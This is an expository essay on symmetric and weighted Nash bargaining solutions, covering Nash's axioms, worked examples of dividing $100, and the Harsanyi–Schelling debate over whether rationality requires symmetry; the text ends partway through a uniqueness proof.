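# Symmetric and asymmetric solutions to two-player bargaining: when a solution may treat the players differently, and why

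## The bargaining problem and what it means to treat players alike

A bargaining problem arises when two players can both gain from an agreement, prefer different agreements, and can each refuse. Typical cases, all listed in John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), are an employer negotiating with a union, two states arranging trade, and a single seller facing a single buyer. Osborne and Rubinstein's *Bargaining and Markets* (1990) traces the formal theory to Nash's work from around that time. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks an agreement for every such problem. Most well-known rules treat the two players alike, but some give one player more weight than the other.

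*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) distinguishes two uses of bargaining rules. People can use a rule to predict what real negotiators will agree on, or to recommend an agreement, as an arbitrator would. The mathematics is the same for both uses, but what counts as a good reason for a rule differs, so an argument about unequal treatment can go wrong because one side is predicting and the other is recommending.

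"Treating the players alike" needs a more exact meaning than it has in ordinary speech, because a rule can treat two people alike and still give one of them twice as much money as the other.

### From agreements to utilities

To set up a bargaining problem, an analyst lists the possible agreements, works out what happens if the talks fail, and finds out how much each player values each outcome. Each agreement then becomes a pair of numbers, player 1's utility and player 2's. The set of all these pairs is S. The pair the players get without an agreement is the disagreement point, d = (d1, d2). The bargaining problem is written (S, d).

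The utilities here are the kind Nash took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. If a person can rank any two lotteries and does so consistently, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

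Utility numbers have no natural zero or unit. If u represents a person's choices, so do 2u and u + 10, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. So comparing one player's utility number with another's is meaningless until someone chooses a common scale.

The curve of the utility function, however, does carry information about the person's attitude to risk. Housman (2025), in lecture slides also titled *The Bargaining Problem*, measures this attitude by asking what chance of winning $10 a person would find exactly as good as $5 for certain. The answer is 50% for a person whose utility equals the amount of money, and about 71% for a person whose utility is the square root of the amount, which makes the second person risk averse. The second person would also find a sure $25 exactly as good as a coin toss for $100, since the toss has an expected utility of half of √100, which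 is 5, and √25 is also 5.

Players can also agree to a lottery. In an example from Kıbrıs, a couple who cannot agree whether to go to the park or the cinema can toss a coin, and each of them values the toss at the average of the two outings. Because the odds can vary, S contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points, which means it is convex. The standard theory also assumes that S is closed and bounded, that it contains d, and that at least one agreement would leave both players better off than at d, since otherwise they would have no reason to bargain.

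Two negotiations with the same S and the same d count as the same problem, even if they differ in other ways. Who did the work, who is in greater need, and how many people each negotiator represents matter only if they change S or d. Kıbrıs notes that this feature, called welfarism, has drawn criticism. It matters a great deal for unequal rules, because giving one player more weight is an obvious way to account for facts that S and d leave out.

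### Nash's four axioms

Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and asked which solutions meet them, rather than trying to model offers and counter-offers. In today's terms there are four conditions, and the example of two people dividing $100 can illustrate each one.

1. Pareto efficiency: no feasible agreement is better for one player without being worse for the other. A rule may not settle on $50 and $40 and leave $10 on the table.
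2. Symmetry: if swapping the players leaves S and d unchanged, both players get the same utility. Two people with the same utility for money, and nothing to fall back on, get $50 each.
3. Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility does not change which real agreement the rule picks. Counting one player's utility in cents instead of dollars moves no money.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if S shrinks but still contains the chosen agreement, and d stays the same, the rule still chooses that agreement. If the rule picks $60 and $40, and a new law then forbids either player to take more than $80, the rule still picks $60 and $40.

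Nash proved that exactly one solution satisfies all four. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains over disagreement,

(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2),

among the agreements that leave neither player worse off than d. This is the symmetric Nash solution.

The axioms do not all stand on equally firm ground. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, describes efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance as mostly undisputed, and points out that these three do not single out one solution. (The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, for instance, satisfies them and often picks a different agreement from Nash's.)

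The disputed axiom is IIA. Nash gave it no name in 1950, and Thomson (2022), in *On the Axiomatic Theory of Bargaining*, prefers to call it "contraction independence" because the usual name presupposes that the removed alternatives were irrelevant. Suppose a rule gives one player $33 of the $100, and a new law caps that player's share at $40. The original split is still possible, so IIA requires the rule to choose it again. But the cap removes only outcomes that were better for that player, and one might well think that the split should change. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised this kind of objection in 1957, and Thomson reports that Nash himself had expressed some misgivings by 1953.

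In Nash's worked example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter nine objects but have no money. The best trade by his rule has Bill giving Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities that Nash assigned, Bill gives up 8 and receives 20, a gain of 12, while Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product of the gains is 60. If Bill also gives Jack a box, the gains become 8 and 6, and the product falls to 48 even though the two numbers are closer. Nash called the utility scales arbitrary, so the 12 and the 5 are not evidence that Bill did better than Jack. But the example does show that a symmetric rule can be applied to two players whose positions differ without equalizing their gains.

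### Ann and Ben divide $100

Ann and Ben have $100 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Ann's utility is the number of dollars she receives. Ben's is the square root of the number he receives, so he is risk averse and she is risk neutral.

If Ann gets x dollars, Ben gets 100 − x. Both utilities are zero at the disagreement point, so the Nash solution maximizes

x × √(100 − x).

Moving one dollar from Ben to Ann, starting from an equal split, raises her gain by 2%, from 50 to 51. Ben's money falls by 2%, but his gain falls by only about 1% because his utility is the square root of his money. The product of their gains therefore rises. It is largest when a small further transfer would raise her gain by the same percentage as it cut his. If Ann has x dollars, a small transfer raises her gain by a percentage proportional to 1/x and cuts his by a percentage proportional to 1/(2(100 − x)).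 These are equal when x = 2(100 − x), so x = 200/3.

Ann gets $66.67 and Ben gets $33.33. The product is about 385 at that split, compared with about 354 at $50 each. Kıbrıs finds the same two-thirds to one-third split when the European Union and a country applying to join bargain over a tariff and the applicant has a square-root utility function.

Under Nash's solution, a player does better as the opponent becomes more risk averse, a general result that Kıbrıs credits to Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981). Suppose Ben's utility is his money raised to some power r between 0 and 1, where a smaller r means more risk aversion. The Nash solution then gives Ann 100/(1 + r) dollars and Ben the rest, so Ben gets $50 when r is 1, $33.33 when r is 1/2, and $20 when r is 1/4.

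It is odd that Ben's dislike of gambles costs him $16.67, since he and Ann both receive certain sums of money. The usual explanation is that bargaining is itself risky because talks can collapse, and a cautious person will concede more to avoid a collapse. This is plausible, but Nash's (S, d) contains no probability of collapse, so the explanation comes from outside the model.

The result also depends on the theory of choice under risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On Risk Aversion and Bargaining Outcomes*, replaced expected utility with Menahem Yaari's dual theory and found that risk aversion then affects the bargain only when the outcome itself is random. Under the dual theory, Ben's caution would not leave him worse off here.

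Even within expected utility there are exceptions. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that are lotteries and might leave a player worse off than no agreement, such as a joint business venture that could lose one partner's savings. The more risk-averse player can then get better terms, roughly because that player needs better terms to agree. Rausser and Simon (2016) found that the usual link between greater risk aversion and worse terms can also fail when one player is more risk averse than the other over almost all gambles, but not all.

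None of this changes the arithmetic for Ann and Ben, who are dividing a sure sum and whose utilities fit the standard result. But whether the risk-averse player gets less in other negotiations depends on what the players are bargaining over. Ben's risk aversion is a fair reason to predict that he will settle for less, but it seems a much worse reason for an arbitrator to award him less.

### A symmetric problem, a symmetric rule and equal shares

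The shares in the $66.67 split are unequal because the players have different utility functions, but the rule that produced them treats the players alike. It satisfies the symmetry axiom and would have given Ben the larger share if he had been the one with the linear utility.

A symmetric problem is one in which S and d stay the same when the players trade places. Ann and Ben's problem is not symmetric, and changing the units of utility does not make it so. If we measure each player's utility as a fraction of the best that player could get, a $75/$25 split gives Ann 0.75 and Ben 0.5. If the problem were symmetric, another agreement would give Ann 0.5 and Ben 0.75. But Ann needs $50 to reach 0.5, and the remaining $50 gives Ben only 0.71.

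Steinerberger illustrates this with cake. A lopsided S may mean that one player is in a stronger position or only that one is hungrier, and the shape of S does not show which.

A difference in what the players have to fall back on also leads to unequal shares. Let both players have linear utility, so that risk plays no part, and let them share 100. If Ann gets x, the Nash product is (x − d1)(100 − x − d2). The two factors always add up to 100 − d1 − d2, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So x − d1 = 100 − x − d2, and Ann's share is

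50 + (d1 − d2)/2.

This assumes that d1 and d2 add up to less than 100; otherwise they have nothing to gain from agreeing. Each extra dollar in Ann's disagreement payoff moves 50 cents of the final split from Ben to her. In Housman's classroom exercise, pairs of people have four minutes to divide $10 and a bag of chocolate. If they fail, person A gets $4 and person B gets nothing. If we leave out the chocolate and treat both utilities as linear, the Nash solution gives $7 to A and $3 to B. Each gains $3 over disagreement, so the surplus is split equally, and A's total is larger only because A's disagreement payoff is higher.

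The table applies the symmetric Nash solution to five versions of the $100 problem. The first four follow the pattern of Kıbrıs's tariff example.

| Utilities and disagreement payoffs | Is the problem symmetric? | Ann's and Ben's money |
|---|---|---|
| Both linear, nothing on disagreement | Yes | $50 and $50 |
| Both square roots, nothing on disagreement | Yes | $50 and $50 |
| Ann's linear, Ben's equal to twice his money, nothing on disagreement | After a change of Ben's unit | $50 and $50 |
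| Ann's linear, Ben's a square root, nothing on disagreement | No, in any units | $66.67 and $33.33 |
| Both linear, Ann gets $40 on disagreement | After a change of Ann's zero, among agreements that both prefer to d | $70 and $30 |

Two equally risk-averse players split the money equally, so Ben's smaller share comes from the difference in risk aversion. When Ben's utility is twice his money, he and Ann get equal dollars, but his utility is 100 and hers is 50. This is another reason not to draw conclusions from comparing raw utility numbers.

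The case with the $40 fallback requires fewer axioms than the square-root case. When the agreements that both players prefer to d form a right triangle, as they do with linear utilities, Housman shows that efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance are enough to place the solution at the midpoint of the hypotenuse. Someone who rejects IIA can therefore still accept the split of $70 and $30. In the square-root case, those three axioms don't determine the split, and IIA is also needed to get $66.67.

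Equal treatment can end with one player getting everything. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) considers an arbitrator who must give a single indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash solution prescribes a coin toss. This solution is symmetric because both people have the same expected utility before the toss, even though only one of them gets the item.

If coin tosses are not allowed, the symmetry axiom needs adjusting. In Peitler's example, the only possible utility pairs are (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Requiring equal utilities would force the players to accept (0, 0), the worst outcome for both. Peitler therefore lets a solution select several agreements as equally good, and requires only that the selected set be symmetric whenever S is. A solution can then select both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), but not (1, 0.9) alone.

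### How far the symmetry axiom reaches

The symmetry axiom directly restricts a solution only on symmetric problems, as Osborne (2018) notes in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides. People often paraphrase the axiom, as Steinerberger does, as the idea that it should not matter who is called player 1, but that condition is stronger. Kıbrıs calls the stronger condition anonymity. It requires that, in any problem, swapping the players' payoff information also swaps their payoffs in the solution.

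A rule can satisfy the symmetry axiom and still favour one player. For example, a rule could use the Nash product whenever the problem is symmetric, or becomes symmetric after a change of scale, and otherwise pick the efficient agreement that Ann likes best. This rule favours Ann in almost every real problem, because real problems are almost never exactly symmetric. Nash's theorem rules it out only because it breaks IIA, the axiom people are most inclined to give up. Anyone checking a rule for bias should therefore also test it on asymmetric problems, swapping the two players' utilities and disagreement payoffs to see whether the results swap too.

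### When the rule itself is asymmetric

An asymmetric solution can give the players unequal utilities even when S and d are symmetric. Suppose two players have $100 to divide, both have linear utility, and both get nothing if they disagree. They are identical in every respect that the model includes, so a rule that gives $70 to whoever is labeled player 1 and $30 to the other is asymmetric.

The symmetric Nash solution can also give $70 and $30. This happens if both players have linear utility and only Ann has a fallback, worth $40. It also happens if neither has a fallback, Ann's utility is linear, and Ben's utility is his money raised to the power 3/7. So we cannot tell from the money alone whether a rule favoured one player. We also need to know S and d, which depend on the players' fallbacks and attitudes to risk, and these are often the hardest facts to establish.

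For the identical players there are no such facts. The extra $20 comes from a weight, a number by which the rule favours a player beyond what S and d already imply. The best-known rule of this type raises player 1's gain to the power 0.7 and player 2's to the power 0.3 before multiplying them. When the players are identical, only something that S and d leave out can justify the 0.7. A good alternative for Ann would belong in d, and nervousness on Ben's part would belong in his utility function, so adding a weight for either would count it twice.

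## Deciding whether the players must be treated alike

A rule that gives $70 to player 1 and $30 to an identical player 2 breaks the symmetry axiom. Whether that is a fault depends on the reason for accepting the axiom. Its defenders have offered four: the players are equally good at bargaining, S and d include everything relevant, rational players could agree only on an equal split, and an unequal split would be unfair. These are claims about different things, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

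### Skill, completeness and fairness

In 1950 Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully, and have equal bargaining skill. He wrote that the symmetry axiom expresses this equality of skill. On this reading, the axiom is a claim about a particular pair of people, and it may be false. If a first-time house buyer faces a professional agent, giving the agent more weight seems the obvious correction.

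But it is hard to see what skill could consist of in Nash's model. Good hagglers bluff about what they would accept and exploit mistakes, but Nash's players can't be bluffed because they know each other's preferences, and they are too rational to make mistakes. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, points out that Nash explicitly corrected the remark about skill in a later paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Binmore compares this with chess, where the analysis of play is the same for a chimpanzee and the world champion Alexander Alekhine if both play optimally. He accepts this as a limitation of modelling people as perfect optimizers. Adding a weight for skill abandons that assumption, which may be sensible, but the analyst can then no longer appeal to Nash's idealized players for support.

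If skill is set aside, the symmetry axiom assumes that S and d include every difference between the players that matters. If they do, and are symmetric, nothing remains that could favour either player. Anyone who insists on equal treatment therefore has to accept this assumption. According to Binmore, Nash's other requirements leave the players' weights open, and symmetry only makes the weights equal.

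Other writers treat the axiom as a moral principle. *Two-Person Bargaining*, an experimental test of Nash's axioms, calls it the "fairness" axiom because it gives equal outcomes to players who have equal possibilities. It acknowledges that differences in bargaining ability and initial power make the axiom hard to demonstrate in actual bargaining, but calls it difficult to quarrel with when all other things are equal. This condition restates the completeness claim. S and d can be symmetric even if one player is starving and the other is rich, and few people would then say that fairness requires $50 each.

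Nash's 1950 paper can be read in both moral and non-moral terms. It describes the solution as what two rational people should expect to gain, and in the same paragraph calls the agreements they might reach "fair bargains". These descriptions are not equivalent if rational people can expect an unfair agreement. John Harsanyi, who did much to connect Nash's solution with a theory of rational play, thought that rational people could not expect an unequal agreement in a symmetric situation. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and deterrence, disagreed.

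### Why a rational bargainer might expect only half

Harsanyi's argument starts from a case in which the two sides are identical, such as two firms that share a market and have the same costs, size, capital and even personalities. He writes that everybody will expect the firms to agree on equal profits, because neither would grant the other better terms than it would receive. In a 1957 paper, he generalized this to the principle that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to make larger concessions than he would make himself under similar conditions.

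For two identical players dividing $100, the argument implies that each can expect exactly $50. Suppose A hopes to get $80. A must then expect B to settle for $20. But B is just as rational as A and in the same position, and A would not settle for $20, so A has no good reason to expect B to do so. The same reasoning rules out either player's hope of getting more than $50, and efficiency rules out leaving any of the money undivided.

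If this argument works, equal division between equals needs no moral premise, and an unequal rule is a mistake about rationality. The weak point is the claim that A would not settle for $20 in B's position, because that depends on what A would expect there.

### Two players who both expect $80 and $20

In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, Schelling (1958) attacked Harsanyi's argument. He set out to show that rationality permits both equal and unequal splits, not that unequal splits are more rational. A revised version of the paper became an appendix to his book *Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960.

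He begins by separating two claims that Harsanyi treats as one. The first is that every bargaining situation has an outcome that any rational player can recognize as the solution. The second is that mathematical symmetry determines which outcome that is. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

Suppose A and B can have $100 as soon as they agree on how to divide it, their utilities are proportional to dollars, and they quickly agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. Schelling asks us to find the mistake. B explains that he expected A to demand $80. He also knew that A expected to get $80 and that A knew B was ready to accept $20. A gives a matching account. The two players' expectations were all correct and consistent with each other.

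Neither player was careless about money, either. If A was going to hold out for $80, B could only choose between $20 and nothing. A could not have got more than $80 from someone who expected to give up exactly that. If B had insisted on $50, both would have been wrong about what was going to happen, and an observer could not have told which of them had been irrational.

We might still feel that we would never have expected that split ourselves. Schelling lists four possible conclusions: no outcome is recognized by all rational players, A and B are irrational, we are irrational, or they were playing a different game from the one we imagine. Nothing in the evidence singles out the conclusion that A and B are irrational. We could define "rational" to require symmetry, but then we would be assuming what we were supposed to prove.

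The example also shows the flaw in Harsanyi's reasoning. Suppose a sign on the blackboard reads "A $80, B $20", and both players take it as settling the matter. In A's chair, B would have expected $80, and A would have conceded it in B's. So B grants A no more than B would have demanded in A's place, as Harsanyi requires. His argument excludes this split only if the sign doesn't count among the "similar conditions", which is the point in dispute.

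One might object that such a pair could never exist, because dividing $100 to the nearest penny allows 9,999 splits that leave both players with something, and two people who pick separately will almost never pick the same one. Schelling agrees that a coincidence is unlikely, and argues that rational players must therefore look for a clue that leads both of them to one outcome. Symmetry is an excellent clue, since only one of the 9,999 splits is equal. But a sign on the wall is also a clue, and so is a notice reporting that two earlier players split $80 and $20. Schelling's informal experiments suggested that people can use such clues to coordinate without communicating. How often players follow symmetry rather than another clue is therefore an empirical question, and Schelling did not claim to know the answer.

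### What a perfectly symmetric negotiation leaves out

Harsanyi assumed that the bargaining process is symmetric as well as the payoffs, with both players following identical rules of behaviour. Schelling worked out what this would mean in practice for a negotiation that ends at midnight. Each player keeps a current offer on record, and at midnight the players divide the money if their offers are compatible and otherwise get nothing. Changing an offer takes some minimum time, so there is a last moment at which a player can begin to change it. If the rules are symmetric, that moment is the same for both players, so each must make a final offer without seeing the other's.

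The talk before that moment matters very little. Either player can refuse every agreement until the last minute and so force a game of simultaneous, silent demands. If that silent game has a clear and efficient solution, neither player can get a better result from a rational opponent by talking, and the players need not arrive before 11:59. Schelling compares this to a race for $100 among people who all run equally fast and know it. Nobody has a reason to run, because every race ends in a tie and the rule for ties decides how the money is awarded.

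If we add a one-way turnstile to the room, a player can leave but not return, and that player's last offer still stands. Whoever leaves first after demanding $80 wins, because the other player can only accept $20 or get nothing. S, d and the players' utilities are as symmetric as before. Even if a coin toss decided who started nearer the exit, giving both players the same chance, the agreement would still be lopsided. The shares would be equal on average, but an analyst who reported only that would miss that the split depends on who leaves first.

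Ordinary negotiations are full of such devices, such as commitments, threats, promises, and ways of cutting off communication, and these are often more available to one side than the other. In one of Schelling's examples, two players must divide 100 equally valuable objects and specify who gets each one. A has demanded 80 particular objects, B has refused, and time has nearly run out. The objects can be split into two piles of 50 in a vast number of ways, and B has not proposed any of them. A's proposal is the only one on which they can both converge, so B may have to accept it. A would lose this advantage if they were dividing money, although S would look much the same.

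Schelling recommended dropping symmetry as a starting assumption without assuming asymmetry instead, so that the symmetric process becomes one case among many. This part of his argument is a weaker objection to Nash's axiom than the $80/$20 example, since a defender can reply that the turnstile is a relevant difference that the model should have included. But a defender who says this concedes that a symmetric S and d are not enough for an equal split, and that we also need to know who can do what, and when.

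### Why Nash's solution might appeal to us anyway

Schelling did see some merit in symmetric solutions, and he devised a thought experiment to show what it was. In it, you picture a graph of the possible utility pairs and find Nash's solution convincing for ordinary bargaining. You then play three games without communicating.

1. You and your opponent each name a utility for yourself. You both get what you named if the pair is feasible.
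2. The rules are the same, except that the pair must lie exactly on the boundary of S, so asking for too little is as bad as asking for too much.
3. You are now partners. If the two numbers form a point on the boundary, you both win the same prize, whichever point it is.

Schelling conjectured that you would choose Nash's point in all three games. In the third, you would choose it because you need a point that your partner will also find obvious, and Nash's definition supplies one. The reason cannot be that the point is fair or reflects anybody's strength, since nothing is left to bargain over.

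He then suggested that the explanation may run the other way, from the silent game to open bargaining. Nash's point helps players coordinate, so it is a sensible choice when their pair of choices must land exactly on the boundary, and then also when the pair only has to be feasible. Someone who knows how the silent game will end has little hope of doing better in open bargaining. On this account a symmetric solution does have appeal, but only in the absence of a better clue, and a dot left on the graph by a printer's error might work just as well.

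This exercise relied on introspection, and Schelling asked his readers to start in a frame of mind that already favoured Nash, so it cannot show that people would choose Nash's point. It does suggest why a mathematician, given a purely mathematical problem, might think rationality requires an outcome that is only a convenient one for the players to coordinate on.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi answered in 1961, in *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games*. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Harsanyi proposed a stronger standard of rationality, under which behaviour in a game should depend only on the payoffs. Signs on blackboards and reports about earlier players do not change the payoffs, so strongly rational players would ignore them.

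If we add that every game has exactly one solution, this standard does yield symmetry. When A and B are identical, exchanging them leaves the payoffs as they were, so the solution must also stay as it was. But the exchange turns $80 for A into $80 for B. Only an equal split survives it. (Without the assumption of a single solution, $80/$20 and $20/$80 could both count as rational.)

The logic is sound, so the dispute is over the premise that a rational player should ignore a fact the other player is going to act on. The usual components of rationality do not require this. *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games* (Harsanyi, 1962) lists the postulates needed to get a determinate solution for every known class of games: players maximize expected utility, respect certain principles of payoff dominance, and have consistent expectations about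 each other. Schelling's pair satisfies these postulates in the ordinary sense of these words. Each player does as well as possible given what the other will do, no other split is better for both, and their expectations match. Harsanyi called the postulates additional to the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

An example Myerson uses to explain property rights poses a stronger challenge to the premise. Two people are standing near an asset worth 99, and each must separately decide whether to claim it. If only one claims it, that person gets it. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If neither does, each gets nothing. The game has two asymmetric equilibria (pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own). In each, one person claims the asset and the other defers. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each claims with a probability of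 99%. They then fight about 98% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of zero.

Players who may look only at payoffs have no way to choose between the two lopsided equilibria, so they are left with the symmetric one. A pair who share a convention about ownership do much better. The owner gets 99 and the other player gets zero, which is no less than in the symmetric equilibrium, so it would be strange to call this pair less rational. Luce and Raiffa had considered a similar game and dismissed both lopsided outcomes, reasoning that any argument for favoring one player could equally be made for the other. Schelling answered that players can work out what to do only from a clue that distinguishes between them, and that a rational player can accept the smaller share when the clue favors the other player.

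The players in the example cannot talk or share the asset, whereas two people dividing $100 can follow Harsanyi's standard and split it equally without wasting anything. For strangers with no shared history, that standard may well give the right answer. But the example does refute the general claim that rational players always ignore everything but payoffs, which Harsanyi needed to rule out a split of $80 and $20.

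Myerson reports another answer from Schelling: a theorist can see any such theory as self-enforcing once people generally accept it. If all negotiators learned Harsanyi's theory and knew that the others had learned it, they would split equally and would be right to. If they had all learned instead to give $80 to the player named first, they would be right to do that. Each theory correctly describes the people who believe it, and neither shows that those who believe the other are mistaken.

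Schelling's argument is more convincing, although the profession did not simply follow him. Innocenti (2005), in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, a history of the debate, concludes that later researchers fully developed only Harsanyi's approach. Myerson sees more of Schelling's influence on later work. He traces Harsanyi's turn towards models of individual strategy to Schelling's criticism, and he describes Harsanyi's later work with Reinhard Selten as the greatest attempt to find a unique solution for every game from its mathematical structure alone.

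### Theories that derive justice from bargaining

The question matters most to contractarians, philosophers who try to derive justice from self-interest by showing that rational people with no moral commitments would agree to fair terms of cooperation. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the leading example. As Koons (1994) summarizes it in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, a just distribution makes the smallest relative benefit from cooperation as large as possible, starting from what people would have without coercion. Gauthier argues that, under suitable conditions, it is rational to accept this kind of justice as a constraint on one's choices. His bargaining rule is a version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, while other contractarians use Nash's. Both rules satisfy the symmetry axiom.

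Critics object that assuming symmetry builds in the fairness that these theories were supposed to derive. Rational people could reach many different agreements, and symmetry helps to select the single one that a theory of justice needs. But if Schelling is right, symmetry does not follow from rationality. It is a substantive constraint on the outcome, so it needs a separate justification. If that justification is moral, the theory assumes part of the impartiality it was meant to explain. If there is no justification, people who would do better under an unequal agreement have no reason to accept the equal one. The objection applies equally to Gauthier's rule and Nash's, so changing the formula does not answer it.

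Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract*, argues that the objection disappears once we understand which question contractarians are asking, and offers a derivation of symmetry that uses no moral assumptions. This strategy is natural because Schelling's pair are not mistaken about the question they face. For imaginary negotiators with no history, names or blackboard, symmetry might be the only clue left, as Schelling allowed. The difficulty would then be to explain why their agreement gives a reason to people who do have a history and might do better by using it.

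Binmore also wants to reach conclusions close to those of the philosopher John Rawls from self-interest alone, but he does not believe in principles of rational bargaining that hold in every context. He argues that the problem has no determinate answer until someone specifies how the negotiation proceeds, so equal weights have to come out of a particular procedure. One candidate is a game that Nash proposed, in which both players make a single demand at the same time. Any efficient split that gives both players something is an equilibrium, including $80 and $20. But if the players are slightly uncertain about exactly which demands are compatible, all the equilibria lie close to the symmetric Nash solution.

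This is a better foundation than an unsupported axiom, but it also assumes symmetry, since the procedure gives both players the same options at the same time. If A makes a demand first and B can only accept or reject it, B ends up with almost nothing. Schelling adds that the small uncertainty is not logically necessary, and sees it as one more suggestive way of choosing among many possible outcomes.

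The best reply to the critics is that an impartial arbitrator can impose symmetry because arbitrators ought to be impartial, not because rationality requires it. This is a good reason, and Schelling's argument does not count against it. *Fair Bargains*, a paper on distributive justice and Nash's theory, takes this approach and treats a bargaining problem as a decision that a fair arbitrator makes for society. Such an arbitrator would apply the Suppes-Sen principle to the players' gains over disagreement. Under this principle, one agreement is better than another if it is better for both players, or would be after we exchanged the two gains in one of the agreements. For example, gains of 25 for A and 85 for B are better than 80 for A and 20 for B, because exchanging the second pair gives 20 for A and 80 for B, which is less for both players.

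This kind of impartiality requires only that $80/$20 and $20/$80 count as equally good. It does not rank $50/$50 above them, because in each unequal split one player gets more than $50. An arbitrator who must choose one split without favouring either player then has a reason to choose the equal one.

Another problem is that Nash's axioms exclude comparisons between one person's utility and another's, which Binmore argues ethical decisions require. He concludes that Nash's solution has no merit as an ethical concept. That seems too strong for the symmetry axiom on its own, because an arbitrator can combine it with a common scale of utility. The arbitrator would still need a way to set that scale. Schelling suggested that arbitrators might try to measure satisfaction psychologically, or might adopt a convention for comparing it, as courts do. Contractarians can't simply use this defence, because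 if they rely on an arbitrator who is fair for moral reasons, they can't also use the arbitration to prove that morality comes from self-interest.

### Predicting, advising or arbitrating

How to judge a solution therefore depends on what it is for. Two identical players, A and B, again have $100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Both have read a notice that the last ten pairs gave $80 to the player in A's seat, and each has seen the other read it.

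| Purpose | A reasonable answer here | What would justify symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agreement | $80 and $20 | Evidence that people in this position split equally, with no cue or procedure that favours one side |
| Advise B | Accept $20 if A will not move, but try to change what A expects first | Good reason to think that A will also treat an equal split as the obvious outcome |
| Arbitrate between A and B | $50 and $50 | A duty of impartiality, and no morally relevant difference that S and d omit |

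Anyone predicting the outcome of bargaining must be willing to give up symmetry if the facts contradict it. Binmore compares the prediction to 2 + 2 = 4, where the only issue is whether the answer is accurate, not whether anyone likes it. Fairness is still relevant if the negotiators care about it and act on it, but whether they do is a factual question that laboratory experiments can help to answer.

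Advice is harder to classify because it sounds like a recommendation. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, treats the theory of rational choice as normative, an account of how rational agents ought to choose. But what B ought to choose depends on what A will do, so good advice to B requires a prediction about A. B's adviser might suggest proposing $50 each before A has said anything, or taking the notice down before A sees it. A's adviser would suggest leaving it up. Both could be giving excellent advice without using a rule that treats the players alike.

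The arbitrator can disregard the notice, since a history of lopsided splits does not by itself make another one fair. Other facts omitted from S and d may matter a great deal. If B did three-quarters of the work that produced the $100, or has four children to feed, an arbitrator might reasonably consider that, and the case for equal shares weakens even though S and d are symmetric. An arbitrator who departs from equal shares then has to say which fact justifies doing so and why.

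The three purposes can also affect one another. Suppose either player can refuse to agree and, at no cost, take the dispute to an arbitrator who will award each player $50. B then has no reason to accept $20, whatever is in the notice, because the arbitrator's award has become the disagreement point.

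## Deriving a solution with unequal weights

An analyst who drops symmetry but keeps the rest of Nash's theory has only one number left to choose. The analyst still needs scale invariance, IIA, and strict individual rationality, which means that both players get strictly more than their disagreement payoffs. Suppose a rule satisfies all three on every problem in which S is convex, closed and bounded, and some agreement is better than d for both players. Then there is a number a, strictly between 0 and 1, such that the rule always picks the agreement that maximizes

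(u1 − d1)^a × (u2 − d2)^(1 − a).

This is the weighted Nash solution, where a is player 1's weight. When a is 1/2, it picks the same agreement as the symmetric Nash solution. In *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, Harsanyi and Selten (1972) arrived at a weighted product of this kind while studying players who are unsure about each other. In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) characterized all the rules that satisfy Nash's axioms other than symmetry.

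### From one triangle to every problem

Every weighted Nash solution satisfies the three axioms. Changing a player's unit multiplies every agreement's product by the same constant, so the same agreement still has the largest product. It also still has the largest product if other agreements are removed. The product is zero if either player gains nothing and positive for at least one agreement, so the agreement with the largest product gives both players something. Only one agreement has the largest product, because if two tied, the point halfway between them would have a larger product, and a convex S contains that point.

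Showing that no other rule satisfies the axioms is harder. The proof starts from one problem, in which two risk-neutral people divide $1. Their possible payoffs form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they receive (0, 0) if they disagree. The steps below follow the usual argument, which *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution* (Qin, Shi and Tan, 2009) also adapts to more general problems.

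1. Apply the rule to the triangle. Its choice is efficient, for a reason given below, and gives both players something, so it lies on the sloping side but not at either end. Call it (a, 1 − a). This fixes the weight.
2. Take any other problem (S, d), and let m be the agreement that maximizes the product with weight a. Measure each player's utility from the disagreement payoff, and choose units so that player 1's gain at m is a and player 2's is 1 − a. In these units d is (0, 0) and m is (a, 1 − a).
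3. No agreement now lies above the line u1 + u2 = 1. At m, a small move raises the weighted product if it raises u1 + u2, because the weights a and 1 − a exactly cancel the sizes of the two gains. If some agreement y had a sum above 1, the convex set S would contain the whole straight line from m to y, and a short step along it would raise the product. But m already has the largest product.
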